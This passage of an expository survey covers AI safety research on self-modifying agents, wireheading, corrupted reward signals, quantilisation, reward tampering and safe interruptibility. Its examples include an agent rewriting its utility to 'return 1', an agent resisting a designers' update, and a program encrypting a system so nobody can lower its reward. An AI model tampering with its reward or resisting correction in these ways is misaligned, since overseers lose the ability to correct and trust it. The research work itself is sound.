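\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h')\big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}_t(h a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma V^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}_t(h')\big]\\
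\text{realistic:}\quad & Q^{\mathrm{re}}_t(h a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma V^{\mathrm{re},\pi_{t+1}}_t(h')\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function $u_t$ throughout. The ignorant agent predicts that its old policy $\pi$ will choose all later actions, even if the action under consideration replaces $\pi$. The realistic agent predicts that the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ will choose them.

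The hedonistic agent acts optimally if it installs a utility function that always returns 1, whatever else the agent does. Every future step then scores 1, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can score higher. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how its later policy will change, because it will judge the outcome by the new utility function.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. Suppose two policies differ only in the successor they install at one step. The agent's beliefs and utilities do not depend on the modification, and its forecast continues with the old policy in both cases, so it values the two policies equally. It may leave itself unchanged or ruin itself, depending on how it breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues expect this fault in agents designed on the assumption that actions affect only the outside world.

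The theorem about the realistic agent starts from a first policy $\pi_1$ that is optimal by the realistic value function. However often the agent rewrites itself, the policy in force at any later step chooses an action as good as the one $\pi_1$ would have chosen, judged by the original utility function:

$$Q^{\mathrm{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q^{\mathrm{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big).$$

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy acts optimally but installs a successor that would respond badly to some percept. The agent assigns every percept a positive probability, so the bad response lowers the expected value of the action that installs the successor. Taking the same world action but installing $\pi_1$ instead would be strictly better, which contradicts the assumption of optimality.

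Everitt and colleagues concede that the realistic agent performs well almost by definition, because they measure performance by expected utility under $u_1$, which the agent maximises. The theorem also shows that the agent's successors will perform as well.

### The chess agent and "return 1"

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its initial utility function is the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces this function with "return 1".

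Suppose good play earns an average utility of 0.6 per step, careless play earns 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. With this discount factor, a constant utility per step adds up to ten times that utility. The agent can make a good move and issue the command in the same step, but afterwards every move scores 1 by its new standard, so it plays carelessly.

| Agent | Value of never issuing the command | Value of issuing it now | Choice |
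|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Issues the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps its utility function |

After the command, the agent earns 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 by the original standard. Only the realistic agent calculates this figure. The ignorant agent calculates 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 because it expects to keep playing well.

If the command took a whole turn and earned nothing, the ignorant agent would value it at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and decline. It would decline because of the lost turn, however, and would still not object to a ruinous change that came with a good move. The hedonistic agent would issue the command anyway, since "return 1" also gives the wasted turn the highest score.

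Once a hedonistic agent has changed its goal, its only aims may be to survive, so that it keeps getting a perfect score, and to prevent anyone from changing the goal back. Everitt and colleagues point to computer viruses as very simple survival agents that can already be hard to stop. The agent may instead be indifferent to being switched off. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

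The realistic agent is safe only in the sense that it won't change its own utility function. Its utility is the reward it receives, so it might still rewrite the chess program to report wins, which is the wireheading problem.

### From one harmless policy to all of them

Hibbard meant his utility agents to avoid wireheading, and had already asked whether such an agent might still delude itself by rewriting its utility function. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proved that it would not, given a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program. He also assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement, because he saw no reason for it to make the effort otherwise.

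Under that last assumption, the agent leaves itself unchanged whenever there is a tie, so Hibbard's proof shows only that a harmless optimal policy exists. The ignorant chess agent has one too, since never issuing the command is among its best options, but issuing it is equally good. Everitt and colleagues drop the assumption, let the realistic agent break ties in any way, and show that every optimal policy then makes only essentially harmless changes. This result is more useful for safety, because designers want to know that the agent won't make harmful changes whichever optimal policy it follows.

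The guarantee holds only along the path the agent actually takes. Suppose a chess agent always opens with its king's pawn. It could install a successor that plays terribly after a queen's pawn opening without lowering its expected utility, because it never expects to reach those positions. The guarantee does cover any reply from the opponent, since the agent gives every percept some probability. But if a hardware fault made the agent play a move it had not chosen, the guarantee would no longer apply to its successor.

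The proof also requires an agent that optimises exactly and knows how each self-modification will affect it. Everitt and colleagues would like to replace this knowledge with a general ability to learn the consequences of self-modification. An agent that is only close to optimal could install a slightly worse successor, which would then choose the next one, and the theorem does not limit how far these errors can build up.

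### Environments that read the agent's code

The realistic value function had a partial precedent in a 2011 formula by Ring and Orseau for agents whose actions include the program that will run next. Both work out the future using the new program, but Ring and Orseau's environments are less restricted. In one paper, the environment can read the agent's code, and in the companion paper, which introduces the delusion box, it can also write that code. The agent can thus change itself into something that no longer pursues its utility function, which Ring and Orseau treat as a form of death.

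The result changes even if the environment can only read the agent's code. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which an agent is offered more reward than any other action would bring if it makes itself unable to do anything except some default action. Suppose the chess agent is offered a reward of 1 at every later step. Accepting is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, compared with 6 for playing on, so even a realistic agent accepts. The theorem does not apply because the payment depends on what the agent has done to itself. If the offer might be a trick that pays nothing, the agent should accept if it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine. If it accepts and the offer is a trick, it can no longer reverse the change.

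Modification independence is also violated if an operator reads an agent's code and treats the agent differently as a result. The assumption suits an agent whose workings nobody inspects, but people running a powerful agent would want to inspect it.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described an earlier design, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its proofs start from axioms that describe its hardware, initial code and utility function. Schmidhuber argued that each rewrite is globally optimal, because the machine must first prove that it would gain nothing by continuing to search for a better one. It can rewrite its utility function too, but only if the change is useful according to the current one, as in the realistic agent's calculation.

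The realistic agent knows the value of each successor, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove it, and a system's ability to prove things about itself is limited. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares used a model similar to Orseau and Ring's to study agents that approve a change only after finding a proof. If such an agent's reasoning about its successors is too powerful, the reasoning becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if it is too weak, the agent can't approve even obviously good ones. Everitt and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent calculates perfectly, so their theorem doesn't show that a machine could carry out the realistic agent's reasoning.

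### The cost of a stable goal

The realistic agent protects whatever utility function it starts with, even a wrong one. Suppose the designers of the chess agent want to update it to spend half its time on checkers, so that it would then earn only 0.3 per step by its original utility function. The update would lower its value from 6 to 0.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3, so the agent would give up as much as 2.7 units of utility to prevent it. Researchers call an agent that accepts such corrections corrigible, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the realistic agent is not. An ignorant agent would see no loss in the update, because it expects to go on playing chess. This is one reason Everitt came to see some merit in ignorant agents.

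The realistic agent may also switch off its own learning if what it learns replaces its utility function, as in the step-by-step value learner that Everitt and Hutter warned against. An agent with one fixed utility function that already allows for later evidence could change its view of what is good without changing its goal. Hibbard similarly notes that learning a better model of the world is already part of the standard framework and needs no self-modification.

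Exploration has the same weakness. Because an agent that only maximises expected utility may explore too little, designers sometimes make it take occasional random actions, or act for a while on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs. By the agent's own estimate, this usually lowers its expected utility. If the chess agent had to make one careless move in ten, its average would drop from 0.6 to 0.55 per step. A realistic agent that could edit its code would have a reason to delete the exploration rule, even if following that rule was the only way it would have learned that its picture of the world was wrong.

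## Learning from a reward signal that may be wrong

An agent can earn reward for the wrong behavior without seizing its reward signal or rewriting its goal. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing video game whose score did not measure what they wanted. The agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over, and lost every race.

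*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper from ANU and DeepMind, treats such failures and wireheading as one problem. It defines "reward corruption" as any gap between true and observed reward, whether it comes from a software bug, a badly chosen score, a faulty sensor, a deceived supervisor or the agent itself. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. The robot doesn't need to understand why, so agents far weaker than AIXI can have this problem. Ordinary learning methods cope with random noise because it averages out over many visits, but the shower reading is too high every time.

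### A model of corrupt reward

The formal model, a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, is simpler than AIXI's setting. It has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. A corruption function $C_s$, which works like the sensor function $d_s$ in value reinforcement learning, turns it into the observed reward:

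$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. In the boat race, it raises the reward on the loop through the lagoon.

Regret measures how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for someone who already knew the environment $\mu$. The agent knows only that $\mu$ belongs to some class $\mathcal M$, so Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its worst case over the class. With $G_t(\mu,\pi)$ for the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect over $t$ steps, the worst-case regret is

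$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mathcal M,\pi)=\max_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\Big[\max_{\pi'}G_t(\mu,\pi')-G_t(\mu,\pi)\Big].$$

If the regret per step approaches 0, the agent eventually does as well as possible, whereas regret that stays near 1 per step means the agent misses almost all the reward it could have earned.

### Why no agent succeeds without assumptions

Suppose that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then no policy has a worst-case regret below half of the largest worst-case regret that any policy could have. The proof pairs each environment with its opposite:

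1. Take any environment $\mu$, with true reward $\dot R$ and corruption function $C$. Build a partner $\mu^-$ with true reward $1-\dot R$ and corruption function $C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x)$.
2. The observed rewards in the two environments are identical, because $C^-_s(1-\dot R(s))=C_s(\dot R(s))$. Any policy therefore behaves the same way in both.
3. At every step, the true rewards in the two environments add up to 1. Over $t$ steps, a policy that earns $G$ in $\mu$ earns $t-G$ in $\mu^-$.
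4. Choose the $\mu$ with the widest gap between the best possible total, $M$, and the worst, $m$. The policy's regret in $\mu$ is $M-G$. The best total in $\mu^-$ is $t-m$, so its regret there is $(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

For example, a robot spends 100 steps either showering or baking cakes, and its sensor shows 1 for both. In one world only baking has true value, and in the partner world only showering does. A robot that always bakes has a regret of 0 in the first world and 100 in the second. A robot that tosses a coin at every step has an expected regret of 50 in each, and by the theorem no robot can do better in both worlds.

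Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since observed reward need not have any connection to true reward if every corruption function is allowed. The theorem is useful because it shows that designers need to state what connection they are assuming.

### When corruption is rare

A natural assumption is that most observed rewards are correct. Everitt and colleagues make this precise by supposing that the designers can guarantee some safe states, such as the laboratory, and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They chose not to assume that observed rewards are always close to the true ones, because a corrupt state can have a high observed reward and a true reward of zero, as when a shower short-circuits a robot's reward sensor.

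They also make the environment easy. It has no traps, the agent can stay in any state, and high rewards are common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2, at least a tenth have a true reward of at least 0.9, and so on.

An agent that maximises observed reward can still fail badly. So can an agent that has beliefs about how its reward might be corrupt and maximises expected true reward, using what it observes only as evidence, as in value reinforcement learning. With $n$ risky states, both can have an average regret of $1-1/n$ per step.

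Suppose there are 100 risky states and the agent can move directly between any two. It visits them all, sees the rewards 0.01, 0.02 and so on to 1.00, and knows that at most two states are corrupt. An agent that thinks corruption is unlikely will settle in the state that shows 1.00. But it would have seen the same rewards if that state were really worth 0.01 and the state showing 0.01 were really worth 1. In that world the agent earns 0.01 per step forever, so its average regret is 0.99. Further visits show the same rewards, so they can't reveal the mistake. Settling in a different state wouldn't solve the problem, since any given state is nearly worthless in some permitted world. The proof requires only that the agent's prior leads it to prefer a single state, as almost all priors do.

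This is a worst-case result. The agent chose well given its beliefs, and it would usually be right if corruption struck states at random. Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the corrupt states are the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random. Designers could give the agent a prior that treats the highest readings as suspect, but it would then do poorly in a world where those readings are accurate. To do well in both worlds, the agent needs either better evidence or a less predictable way of choosing.

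### Learning about a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a robot's reward sensor malfunctions in the shower, everything it learns about the shower's reward is therefore distorted. With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn the reward of one state while in another. For example, the robot could stand in the kitchen, where its sensors work, and ask someone whether it should be in the shower.

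Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt and that a corrupt state can distort any reading taken there.

| Feedback | Readings taken in $s_1$ | Readings taken in $s_2$ | Possible true rewards of $(s_1,s_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | $s_1$: 0, $s_2$: 1 | $s_1$: 0, $s_2$: 1 | (0, 1) |
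| Ordinary | $s_1$: 0 | $s_2$: 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, both states give the same two readings. If those readings were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible. With ordinary feedback, either reading could be corrupt, so the agent can rule out only that both are wrong.

In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. For example, if at most three states are corrupt, observations from seven different states are enough, because at least four of them are correct and agree with each other. The average regret of an agent that models corruption then falls to zero.

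In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has made every observation, and the proof gives an upper limit on the expected time this takes. For an open grid with 25 squares and five actions, the limit is about $8\times10^{16}$ steps. A real agent would probably need far fewer, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee of speed.

Ordinary reward feedback meets the conditions only if there is no corruption, because the agent can observe a state's reward only from that state. Everitt and colleagues think two other sources of feedback could realistically meet them. An agent that learns values from stories can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere, and a supervisor can evaluate situations carefully while the agent is back in the laboratory.

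Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case, because the agent learns from a person's actions, which mostly reveal the value of nearby states. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in $s_2$ always sees the person trying to stay there. Either the person prefers $s_2$, or they prefer $s_1$ and the agent's sensors misreport their actions in $s_2$. Both explanations predict the same movements between states, and the agent learns nothing about the person's preferences in $s_1$. If it considers sensor faults unlikely, it stays in $s_2$ forever, even if that is the wrong state. The example is somewhat contrived, and Everitt and colleagues accept that such agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary reward learners.

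### Choosing at random among good options

An agent with no second source of evidence about its reward can still avoid simply choosing the state with the highest observed reward. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016 as a way to limit how hard an agent optimises. The quantilising agent in the 2017 paper explores until it has seen every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold $\delta$ and stays there.

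Suppose all $n$ states are risky and at most $q$ are corrupt. Because high rewards are common, the chance of picking a bad state is at most $q/((1-\delta)n)$. Any other state on the list has a true reward of at least $\delta$, so the agent can expect at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)n}\right)$$

per step. A higher threshold improves the honest options but shortens the list, which makes a corrupt choice more likely. The best compromise is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/n}$, which gives an average regret of at most

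$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2.$$

In the earlier example with 100 states and two possible corruptions, the threshold is about 0.86. Fifteen states qualify, at most two of them are bad, and the agent's guaranteed average is 0.74 instead of 0.01. The guarantee depends heavily on how rare corruption is. The agent can expect at least 0.94 per step if one state in a thousand is corrupt, 0.47 if one in ten is, and 0.18 if a third are.

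Randomness helps here for the same reason it helps Quicksort, a standard sorting method. Quicksort is fast on most lists but slow on a few, and shuffling the list first prevents anyone from reliably supplying a slow one. Likewise, an agent that picks states at random has no single preferred state whose reward might be corrupt.

Other kinds of randomness work less well. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state. A quantiliser picks between the two states at random, so it goes to the good state half the time.

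In most real tasks, an agent can't earn reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues define a general version that picks among policies. They require the policies to earn their reward from different states, because otherwise the candidates could all be different routes through the same corrupt state. This version is purely theoretical because it has to evaluate every fixed policy. Its guarantee is also weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards.

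In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a quantiliser willing to give up that much of its score could choose among many winning routes. Wireheading might score far more than doing the intended task, so an agent would have to accept a much lower observed reward to avoid it. The authors hope that few policies lead to wireheading, since tampering may take deliberate effort.

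### The 2017 experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation in a grid of 25 tiles, using the AIXIjs software. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. They compared the quantiliser with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. One version took a random action 10% of the time, while the other, softmax, chose actions with higher estimated reward more often. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time.

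The table gives the average true reward per step. The last column gives the value predicted from the quantiliser's definition, which is 0.9 times the chance of picking a goal tile rather than the corrupt one.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, $\delta=0.2$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.8$ | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
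| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, with an observed reward of about 0.92. The quantiliser's observed reward was similar, but its true reward was much higher. With two or four goal tiles, the quantiliser's results were close to the prediction.

With one goal tile, the average falls from 0.378 to 0.049 as the threshold rises, which is harder to explain. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and admit the goal and corrupt tiles, so the choice of threshold should make no difference. Something in the implementation probably favoured the corrupt tile.

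The experiments also do not test the theorem directly. For one corrupt tile in 25, the formula gives a threshold of 0.8 and a guaranteed true reward of 0.64, but the guarantee holds only if high rewards are common. In the experiments, at most four tiles had a true reward above 0.1. The quantiliser's results varied widely between runs because it eventually chooses one tile and stays there. With four goal tiles, it should still end up on the corrupt tile in about a fifth of runs.

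### A judge who is wrong everywhere

Majority voting and quantilisation both depend on corruption being confined to a few states. This is plausible for a faulty sensor, whose errors depend on where the agent is, but a biased human judge makes the same mistake wherever the agent is. If every observation reports that judge's opinion, the majority will be wrong however many observations there are. Everitt and colleagues recognised that human misjudgements need different assumptions from sensor faults.

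Hiring more raters helps only if their errors are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' state can push their judgements in one direction, and that raters who work under the same conditions can share the bias. A reward model, a neural network trained to predict human preferences, is then likely to learn the bias too.

Language models already show this effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more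 answers made the chosen answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less likely on the others.

The reward signal can also be wrong when a model's own consensus replaces human judges. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) examines systems that reward an answer for matching the model's other attempts. When the most common answer is wrong, stronger agreement makes the reward less accurate.

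The reasoning behind the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to biased people. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a biased user in one environment and an unbiased user in a suitably rescaled environment look the same to a passive observer. The agent cannot tell them apart by making more observations of the same kind, so it needs information that doesn't depend on the user's biased judgement.

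Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, cite the 2017 theorem in support of one such approach. They train a model on examples of human behaviour for which the true rewards are known, and it learns to infer rewards from behaviour that may be far from optimal. The known rewards serve the same purpose as safe states. The method scored close to the best possible on an existing benchmark, but its guarantee holds only if people behave the same way when the model is used as they did in the training examples. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward when an answer endorses a false belief, which requires a reliable way to detect such answers.

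### Later work on the model

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that can detect some corruption without decoupled feedback. It assumes that true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, while corrupt rewards stand out as spikes. The algorithm looks for states whose reward differs too much from that of nearby states, and replaces the suspect readings with cautious estimates based on trustworthy ones.

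In one small grid, the true reward rose steadily towards a goal worth 10, but two distant corners showed a reward of 11 instead of their true 6. A standard agent went to a corner and earned a total true reward of 48. The agent with the detector earned 64, as much as an agent that could see the true rewards, though it needed 1.8 times as many training episodes. The method requires designers to supply a suitable measure of distance between states, and it would miss a biased judge who overrates a whole region by a similar amount, because that produces no spike in the reward.

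The 2017 paper also assumes that the corruption function never changes, but raises the question of what would happen if the agent could influence it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this case. Its agent asks a supervisor how good an action would be in the agent's current situation. It chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

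Suppose working deserves an approval of 1, and pressing a certain button deserves 0 but adds 10 to any feedback the agent receives at that step. An ordinary agent receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. If the decoupled agent presses the button half the time, the button adds an average of 5 to the feedback, whichever action the agent asks about. The average feedback is then 6 for working and 5 for pressing the button, so the agent learns to work. In general, the expected update to the agent's policy is the same as it would be without tampering.

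The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the approval, whichever action the agent asks about. A button that raised approval only for pressing that button could defeat the method. The supervisor also has to judge the long-term effects of each action correctly. The method reduced tampering in REALab, a simulated world that DeepMind built for such tests.

Other research limits how often corruption happens instead of where. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary replace a fraction of the rewards with arbitrary values. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also lets the adversary falsify the agent's reading of which state it has reached, which the 2017 paper had left open. When most readings from each state are correct, an agent can learn a lot by returning to that state, but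 this wouldn't help the robot in the shower, where every reading is false.

Researchers have also recently studied when designers can safely let an agent optimise an imperfect substitute for the true reward. A substitute is unexploitable if no change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and colleagues about such substitutes. If the agent can choose from a sufficiently rich range of policies, the only useful unexploitable substitutes rank policies exactly as the true reward does. If it has only finitely many policies, other unexploitable substitutes generally exist. The 2026 paper proves a similar impossibility result for errors in an agent's model of the world, but finds no matching guarantee for finite sets of policies.

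In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about the true reward a substitute must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. The amount grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the agent needs in case it can't reach the first. They suggest that for an agent maintaining a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

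Their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes that share the same value, but still assumes that the groups are independent. People's judgements about one case are usually much more informative about other cases than either version assumes, so the real requirement could be far smaller.

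Marklund and colleagues' remedy, like the quantiliser, limits how hard the agent optimises, in this case by penalising it for moving away from a harmless baseline policy. They prove that, under a mild condition, the agent can then achieve better results than the baseline even with a substitute reward that carries very little information about the true reward. The theorem shows that a suitable substitute and penalty exist, but designers would still have to find them without being able to measure the true reward.

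## Designs that remove the incentive to tamper with reward

Quantilisation limits the damage a corrupt reward can do, but it doesn't change what a capable agent could gain by corrupting the reward. In his doctoral thesis, Everitt looks for designs under which the agent would gain nothing by doing so. While working on it, he asked in *Controlling Arbitrarily Intelligent Systems* (Everitt, 2016) whether it is possible, even in principle, to design a superintelligent system that people can control. Isolating or encrypting the reward signal is unlikely to work for long, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. The alternative is an objective that gives the agent no incentive to tamper with the reward.

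### The framework of the thesis

Everitt and Hutter set out the framework in a technical report from the same year as the thesis, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018). They sort agents by the source of their reward, which may be a program, a person who watches the agent, or a reward function that the agent learns from people as it acts. For each source, they describe how the agent's goal can diverge from its designers' goal and propose changes to prevent this. They present these changes together as a high-level blueprint for agents that share their designers' values. In a lecture that July, Everitt (*Block 3*, 2018) presented the framework as a way to model many safety problems formally and to evaluate combinations of solutions.

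The report also defines misalignment as a number. Let $\tilde u$ be the agent's utility function and $\dot u$ the designers' utility function, expressed in terms of the histories that the agent sees. Misalignment is the expected gap between them,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\,|\dot u-\tilde u|\,\big],$$

after rescaling both functions to have mean 0 and variance 1. If there are two equally likely outcomes, an agent that shares its designers' preferences scores 0, and an agent with the opposite preferences scores 2. The expectation covers only what the agent actually does, so a fault in its utility function doesn't count if the agent never reaches the situations where the fault matters.

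In the report's model, unlike AIXI's, the world can also change the agent's policy. A "self-corruption aware" agent accounts for these changes when it predicts the results of a policy, and a "self-corruption unaware" agent does not. These closely resemble the realistic and ignorant agents from the 2016 work on self-modification.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) replaced the report with a simpler analysis based on diagrams. The final version, from 2021, adds Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors. The paper concerns reward tampering, in which the agent changes the process that produces its reward. Everitt and Hutter distinguish this from reward gaming, in which the agent only exploits a badly chosen score, as the boat that circled the lagoon did.

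An agent can tamper with the reward function or with the information that goes into it. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a program that maintains a computer system tampers with its reward function. It finds a variable in memory that perfectly tracks its reward, raises it far beyond its normal range, and then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower the value again. A robot that glues a picture in front of its camera, so that its task appears complete, tampers with the input instead.

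### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram shows an agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows information the agent has when it decides.

The agent can gain from tampering with something only if its decisions can affect that thing and that thing can affect its rewards. In the diagram, this requires a chain of arrows from a decision, through that thing, to a reward. Let $A_1$ be the agent's first action, and let $S_2$, $R_2$ and $\Theta^R_2$ be the state, reward and reward function at the next step. The designers want the agent to earn reward by changing the world, through the chain $A_1\to S_2\to R_2$. If the agent can also change its reward function, the diagram contains a second chain, $A_1\to\Theta^R_2\to R_2$.

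The chains from a variable to a reward are harmless if every one passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, because the variable then matters to the agent only as a source of information. The agent may have a reason to make the variable more informative but gains nothing by falsifying it. A graphical test can also identify information that is useless for a decision, and the analyst can then delete the dotted arrow that represents it.

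The arrows show what can affect what, but not the size or sign of the effect. If no chain of arrows runs through the reward function, no choice of probabilities and rewards can make tampering worthwhile. If there is a chain, tampering may still be pointless, for example because the reward function already gives every state the maximum reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove there is one, so Everitt and Hutter claim only that a standard agent "may" have an incentive to tamper. Ruling out an incentive also depends on the diagram being correct, since a missing arrow could complete a chain through the reward function.

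### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there. Two special tiles hold the parameters of the reward function:

$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\cdot(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\cdot(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

At the start, $\theta_{\text{diamond}}=1$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}}=-1$, which matches what the user wants. When the agent steps on a parameter's tile, that parameter changes sign.

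The grid contains one diamond and three rocks. Suppose they all fit into the goal area and only the final step counts. An agent that delivers just the diamond earns a reward of 1. A standard reward maximiser instead steps on the rock tile first and then delivers everything, which earns it 4 but gives the user a utility of 1 − 3 = −2.

The remedy goes back to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. At each step, the agent looks up its current reward function, simulates the futures its possible actions would lead to, and scores every state in them with that function. Everitt and Hutter call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation. The agent no longer gains by making its future reward function more generous, because it doesn't use that function to score its plans. It also can't alter the function it does use, because that function was in place before it chose its action.

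The agent must be able to use the reward function to evaluate a state without visiting it. This is often feasible, since the reward function is usually a computer program. But an agent that plans with a learned model of its rewards lacks this protection. If it accidentally steps on the tiles a few times, an accurate model will predict that tampering leads to high reward, and the agent will start to tamper deliberately. Applying the current reward function only to the rocks and diamonds does not produce this prediction.

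An agent that scores plans with its current reward function may later have a different one, and would then undo its earlier work. Everitt and Hutter call this problem time inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent accounts for future changes to its reward function when it plans, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current function will never change.

| Plan | Reward received | Value to a TI-considering agent | Value to a TI-ignoring agent | User's utility |
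|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the tiles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross the rock tile on the way | 4 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The TI-considering agent foresees that after crossing the tile it would deliver the rocks as well, so it avoids the tile. The TI-ignoring agent expects to deliver only the diamond whether or not it crosses. It has no reason to seek out the tile, but it will walk across it if that is the shortest route, and will then fill the goal area with rocks.

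### Ignoring a change of goal as a way to accept correction

In 2016, Everitt and his co-authors had treated this kind of indifference as a hazard. The later work counts it as an advantage too, because an indifferent agent has no reason to resist a user's correction. The names changed along with the assessment:

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees its change of goal | Realistic | Corruption aware | TI-aware | TI-considering |
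| Plans as if its goal won't change | Ignorant | Corruption unaware | TI-unaware | TI-ignoring |

The argument for accepting correction rests partly on a result about how an agent reacts to being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it indoors. Trying to fetch a box is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. The designers chose the right rewards, but the robot treated the interruptions as part of its task.

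Orseau and Armstrong instead model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. When the operator presses the button, a separate interruption policy chooses the actions. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as it could if nobody would interrupt it again.

Whether a learning method has this property depends on how it estimates the future. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both update their estimate for the last action using the reward they received plus the estimated value of what comes next:

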